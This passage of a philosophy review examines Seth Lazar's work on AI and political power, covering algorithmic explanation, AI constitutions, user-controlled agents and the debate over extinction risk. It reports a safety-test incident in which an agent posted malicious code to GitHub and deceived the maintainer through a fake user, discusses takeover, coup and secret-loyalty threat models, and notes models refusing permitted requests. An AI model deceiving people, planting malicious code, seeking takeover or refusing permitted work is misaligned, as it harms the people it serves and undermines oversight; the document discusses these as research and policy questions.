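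Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the rules matter. An automated system averaged people's income over time and sent thousands of them notices to repay benefits, often wrongly. In a hypothetical case, someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they properly claimed benefits. To see the mistake, citizens needed to know that the government was averaging incomes, and they didn't need research on neural networks for that. Lazar says the government had no business applying this rule.

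One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would prefer a poorly understood treatment to a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that doctors can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust them and share their aims. A court that uses software to predict reoffending often lacks these advantages. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody will learn what that person would have done if released. This is a good reply, but it implies that people can tolerate opacity where testing and trust are strong.

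Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make a broader objection in *No right to an explanation*. They argue that in most cases a right to an explanation is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what people want from it than some alternative. They apply this to explanations of single decisions, explanations based on public reason, and higher-level explanations of whole systems. Lazar's MINT Lab lists Karlan and Kugelberg as affiliates. Their abstract doesn't name him, and he defends a duty to the community rather than a right of each individual, so the paper shouldn't be read as a direct reply. But the system-level explanations they reject are close to the ones he wants.

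Lazar can answer the charge that other methods would work better, because he thinks explanation is part of what makes power legitimate. An audit could catch every mistake and still leave citizens without an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg's other complaint is harder for him to answer. They point out that governments also rely on natural and social science that most citizens can't follow, and they see no good reason to demand more justification for algorithms. Lazar could apply his standard to all governing power, whether or not it involves computers, and his premises suggest that he should. He would then have to say, for example, how much of an epidemiologist's model a government must explain before it closes schools.

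Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the kind of explanation that people's moral reasons call for. He considers judging systems by their outcomes instead. For Lazar, good outcomes would satisfy only the "what" test, so the dispute is partly about whether the other two tests matter for their own sake.

### Language models and their constitutions

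The same questions arise when a company writes down how its language model should behave. Anthropic introduced a method called Constitutional AI in 2022. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Engineers use those choices to train a second model to score answers, and use the scores to train the first model further. People write the principles, but a model applies them, both in training and when it answers users.

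In the second lecture, Lazar expands on his complaint that developers govern users through alignment. Users can read OpenAI's policies, but the models he examined sometimes refused requests that the policies allowed. Users couldn't tell whether a refusal by GPT-4 came from its original training, later fine-tuning or a separate filter. Lazar wants developers to commit in advance to public, democratically authorised rules, and then govern by them.

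Lazar welcomed the publication of the first constitution for Anthropic's model Claude as "a positive step forward", but complained that it was still unclear how Claude applied it. That constitution was a fairly short list of principles. The one that Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer and gives reasons for most of its guidance. Anthropic kept a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise relied more on Claude's judgement than on fixed rules. It also instructed Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately, and listed fair process, accountability and transparency among the signs of legitimate power.

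The new document partly meets Lazar's demand for publicity, because people can now argue with the company's reasons as well as its rules. His complaint about how Claude applies the text still stands, and the greater reliance on judgement may strengthen it, because users will find it harder to predict what Claude will do. Judges also use discretion, but they give reasons that a higher court can review. A model can give reasons too, but Lazar notes that language models are generally poor at explaining themselves. Developers could explain the system as a whole, for example by publishing how Claude handles thousands of similar requests and whether it treats them alike.

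The new constitution does little to help Anthropic pass the who test, because Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it, and users have no vote. A user who took the constitution's standards of fair process and accountability seriously could reasonably ask why those standards don't give users more control over Anthropic.

### Agents that work for their users

AI agents, which carry out tasks for people by using other software, could shift some of this power to users. In the second lecture, Lazar imagines an agent that asks people what they want to see, searches their feeds for it and explains its choices. It might also remind them of their resolutions when they are about to post something angry. Because it could ask about their preferences directly, it wouldn't need to track everyone's behaviour or keep people scrolling. Lazar had GPT-4o in mind, and models have improved so much since then that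 the harder question is now who will control the agents. He thought the existing platforms were most likely to build them.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar develop this worry in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025). They argue that if the dominant internet companies or their challengers control people's agents, those companies will probably extend surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They favour "agent advocates", which users control. To make these possible, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for safety and for connecting different systems, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. All three measures are needed together, because a shopper gains little from controlling an agent if the largest marketplace can block it and admit only its own.

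Lazar's second lecture contains an argument against relying on agent advocates. He is sceptical there of "middleware", which would let users choose their own recommender system for a social media platform, because feeds that suit each person can still add up to a bad public sphere. Agent advocates face the same problem, as Lazar's worry about assistants that serve only their users suggests. He hopes agents could coordinate and take collective harms into account, but somebody would then have to decide which harms count and when an agent should hold back from doing what its user wants. Whoever decides that will be governing, and will have to pass the same three tests.

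Lazar and several colleagues also proposed an AI Power Disparity Index in 2025, which would combine indicators to measure how much power various actors have to shape the AI ecosystem. Researchers could use it to see whether agents were moving power from platforms to users, or only to the companies that supply the models. The score would depend on which indicators the designers included and how they weighted them, and even an accurate score couldn't show whether anyone was entitled to that power.

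## How to choose between studying power and studying extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers. The same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. They wrote that extreme risks should be part of the conversation but shouldn't dominate it, and they supported precautions against dangers that had not yet appeared.

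Their argument has four steps:

1. People who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously could do whatever harm a rogue AI could do, and they will probably do it sooner.
2. Concentrating on rogue AI may make this worse, because the industry leaders who warn about it have proposed regulations that would entrench their own power.
3. A global priority has to be urgent. Most signatories seem to think that runaway AI is "a way off", or they would be closing their data centres. AI is already harming people, and governments can reduce that harm now.
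4. Institutions that deal with today's risks will also be better placed to deal with new ones.

Few people have replied to the essay directly. One technologist, on a sabbatical to study existential risk, posted a point-by-point reply online soon after the essay came out. Academic replies mostly defend concern about existential risk in general. For example, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs arguments from newspapers and blogs and doesn't discuss Lazar. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk.

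### Rogue humans and rogue AI

The technologist pointed out that the signatories also worry about malicious people causing extinction. That is a fair reply, since the statement doesn't say who or what would cause it. The reasoning also has a gap, because even if terrorists using AI kill thousands of people before any AI system goes rogue, a rogue system could still do far more damage later.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a bolder version, which holds that AI endangers humanity only through human failings, so reducing those failings would make studying AI takeover unnecessary. They reply that several research teams could each behave sensibly and still create a danger when someone combines their results. If that counts as a human failing, then so does every technological accident, and the advice to reduce human failings is empty. They add that humanity may get only one chance to handle a superintelligence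 correctly.

A recent incident is hard to classify. During a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, then used a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported the case from a lecture by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The testers weren't malicious, but they had let the agent reach a real website, which Lazar and his co-authors could call negligence. If they do, the category "rogue humans" will cover almost any accident with an AI system and will no longer give a reason to study people rather than the systems.

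### Who gains from regulation

The technologist also defended the signatories' motives. Hinton, for example, had left a well-paid job at Google to speak freely. But Lazar and his co-authors can accept that everyone was sincere. If only the richest companies can afford a licence, a licensing law protects them from competition whatever their reasons for proposing it.

It is less clear that laws about extreme risks usually entrench big companies. Swoboda and colleagues note that powerful industries, such as tobacco and energy, have typically played down the dangers of their products. They also describe how California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because of the burden on the state's AI companies. The effect of a safety law depends on its design, and a law that applies only to the largest models could even help smaller companies compete.

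Lazar continued this criticism in his 2024 interview with Imbue. He thought concern about extinction had contributed to a rush to regulate systems that nobody understood well enough, and that this rush could limit the decentralisation of power. He also suspected that people liked to focus on extinction because almost everyone agrees it would be bad, whereas they would have to argue about what kind of future they want.

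### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of the extinction statement often say it draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

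Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, though the smaller increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One result in the second experiment suggested that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it.

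This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about bias or misinformation. But it leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. Those effects matter more to Lazar's case than readers' worries do.

An earlier review looked at such indicators during 2023. It found that the American executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as extreme risks. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. In the review's model of web searches, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and interest in the League rose by the same amount. Most other effects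 were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumed that no hidden cause affected several kinds of search at once, which is unlikely. Some evidence also pointed the other way, since three of the four roundtables on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

Swoboda and colleagues cite this review and conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. They acknowledge some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. The evidence counts against the claim that attention to extinction must draw attention away from other work, but it all comes from 2023 and 2024, before the much starker warnings of 2026.

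### Is runaway AI still "a way off"?

The technologist made three points about urgency. Extinction is permanent, whereas people can recover from inequality or concentrated power. Many experts expected human-level AI within decades, and making it safe might take that long. And a company that shut down its data centres would only let less careful rivals overtake it.

The point about rivals explains why a worried company might not stop on its own, but it doesn't excuse worried researchers from calling for every company to stop. Lazar and his co-authors said researchers should do that if they thought extinction was close. The permanence of extinction raises the stakes, but a researcher choosing a subject also has to consider how likely extinction is and how much one more person's work would reduce the risk. People also may not always be able to recover from concentrated power, since a dictatorship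 with capable enough AI might be very hard to remove.

By November 2026 at least one prominent researcher thought the danger was close. Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence in that time unless the industry slowed down. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

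Christiano's 10% is a judgement, and other experts may give very different estimates. But the 2023 essay relied on a claim about what informed people believed, and that claim is now out of date. Christiano has also partly met the essay's challenge. He wants AI companies to suspend work on better training algorithms until they can keep adversaries from stealing the results. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

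Anyone who accepts his estimate can't justify putting present harms first by saying that runaway AI is remote. By the essay's reasoning, they should want the companies to hand everything over to national governments. That would make Lazar's questions about power more pressing, because somebody would have to decide which governments should take over and what limits they should face.

Lazar (2024) gave a different reason for his priorities in the lecture *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?* He separated the risks of existing systems and their incremental improvements from those that depend on a major scientific breakthrough. He would put existing systems first, even if the stakes are lower, because people have to understand a technology before they can reduce its risks at a reasonable cost. For risks that depend on a breakthrough, he recommended resilient institutions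 and research communities that can adapt.

This argument doesn't depend on a date, so the warnings of 2026 weaken it less than they weaken the essay. But it is hard to tell which dangers still depend on a breakthrough, because one that seemed to in 2024 may now need only the next few models. And if the first system capable of taking over appears before anyone understands it, waiting for that understanding could be the worst choice.

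Two other philosophers spoke at the Australian National University event where Lazar gave this lecture, according to MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* (2024). Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini considered recent objections to the classic argument that advanced AI would seek power, and still found "cause for serious concern". David Thorstad argued that philosophers who expect self-improving AI to quickly and far surpass human intelligence rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Neither talk was a reply to Lazar, but a researcher who wants the philosophical case for and against extinction risk could start with them.

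### What the technical agenda leaves out

Lazar developed his hopes for better institutions with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and noted that major companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that handled harms from current systems. According to a summary in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), the technical agenda can't answer questions such as how to hold developers accountable and how to govern a potentially transformative technology.

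Lazar and Alondra Nelson proposed a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, firms and institutions around it. A technical researcher might test whether a model follows its developer's instructions, and a sociotechnical researcher would also ask who gives them, whether the developer profits from cutting the tests short, and who could stop a release.

Lazar's lab co-hosted a workshop at Stanford that November for safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe how the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell used a mathematical result from safety research to argue for including more people. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that if someone cares about several things but gives a machine a goal that covers only some of them, then under mild assumptions the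 machine will eventually make things arbitrarily bad for that person by taking resources from whatever the goal omits.

Suppose a hospital gives its day ward, clinic and night ward four hours of a specialist's time each. A scheduling system that scores only the day ward and the clinic will take all four hours away from the night ward. This leaves the night patients worse off than before the system arrived, rather than just excluded from its benefits. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the things a system omits may be what other people care about. Workshop participants replied that the proof treats the things people care about as independent. If the specialist's daytime work also helped the night patients, they might not end up worse off.

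Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an attempt to include the public in training a language model, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for it. His team trained a model on the most widely supported rules, and it performed as well as one trained on the company's own rules and was slightly less biased. Some of the audience doubted that private companies should lead democratic exercises at all. Lazar's account supports that doubt, because a company that picks the procedure and can ignore its outcome remains in charge.

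Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for many years, objected to broadening the idea of safety. He told Semafor that preventing AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair are different problems and need different names. He suspected that researchers on bias were stretching the word "safety" to shut down efforts to prevent extinction. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) also reports Nelson's answer that academics and companies had used the term broadly from the start. Separate names would do no harm. But Yudkowsky's suspicion has the same weakness as the essay's suspicion of company leaders, because it concerns motives and doesn't address the argument for sociotechnical research.

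Some alignment researchers have made that argument themselves. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) warned colleagues that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of how others apply it. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), including the alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, cite Lazar and Nelson in their *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* and find that people on the two sides largely want the same outcomes.

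The essay's claim that institutions for present risks prepare people for later ones holds for some institutions more than others. Outside inspectors with access to a company's models could look for both bias and signs of dangerous capabilities. An appeals process for suspended accounts would help users but do very little to prevent an AI takeover.

### Where the two subjects meet

Since 2023, several researchers on catastrophic risk have turned to questions about power. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and his co-authors asked how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but AI systems could take over their work. A company could also build secret loyalties into models that an army later adopts. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, such as a sudden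 takeover, from accumulative existential risk, in which smaller harms weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Even Christiano defines a takeover in terms of power. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require it.

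Lazar has moved towards studying catastrophic risk. According to an attendee's notes in *Catastrophic Risks in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued at the Canberra event that regulation could address current and catastrophic risks together, and mentioned new chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argued that states could cause a catastrophe by building autonomous cyber weapons and losing control of them, even if no one invents superintelligence. They think safety researchers have neglected this danger by concentrating on superintelligence, while military ethicists have concentrated on physical weapons.

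They want states to keep such weapons away from proxy groups, pay for research into defences, and make sure people can run water and power systems by hand. They don't expect a ban to work, because cyber weapons are cheap, leaked code spreads quickly, and a state can't show its weapons to inspectors without making them useless. They also ask researchers to consider withholding some models and code. That advice is reasonable, but it conflicts with Lazar's wish to spread power more widely, since whoever keeps a dangerous model private also keeps the power it gives.

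MINT Lab now lists "Post-AGI Political Philosophy" among its projects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and the lab notes on its website that on some definitions it already exists. The project is about how people should live together in political communities once they have powerful AI. In February 2026 the lab helped organise a workshop on designing institutions for that situation.

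### What still divides them

One disagreement is about method. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors proposed a theory of gradual disempowerment, in which AI slowly replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and institutions stop serving people because they no longer depend on them. Dubber and Lazar object that such accounts show only that disaster is conceivable and give no guidance on what to do. They are right that policymakers need more than a conceivable scenario. But where humanity has only one chance to avoid disaster, it may have to act before there is much evidence.

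Gradual disempowerment is also awkward for Lazar's own theory. His what, how and who tests apply to people who govern others. If humans lose influence through millions of separate decisions to automate, there may be nobody to apply the tests to. Jørgensen's question about which options people need to avoid oppression may be more useful in that case.

The two groups also object to concentrated power for different reasons. A longtermist will worry most about a permanent dictatorship, because it could ruin the whole future. Lazar would object even to a temporary, benevolent one, on grounds of equality. A philosopher who doesn't find that objection persuasive has good reason to work on extinction and permanent dictatorship first.

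Short timelines don't settle the choice by themselves, because they count against slow research on either subject. If the risk of a takeover stayed at 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for five years would be 0.9 to the power of five, or about 59%. A five-year project would then arrive too late about two times in five, whether it was on the legitimacy of platforms or on how to give AI safe goals. A philosopher who takes Christiano's estimate seriously should therefore prefer questions that could yield useful answers within months. One is how outsiders could check an AI company whose security is tight enough to keep out spies, since the secrecy that prevents theft can also hide abuses of power.
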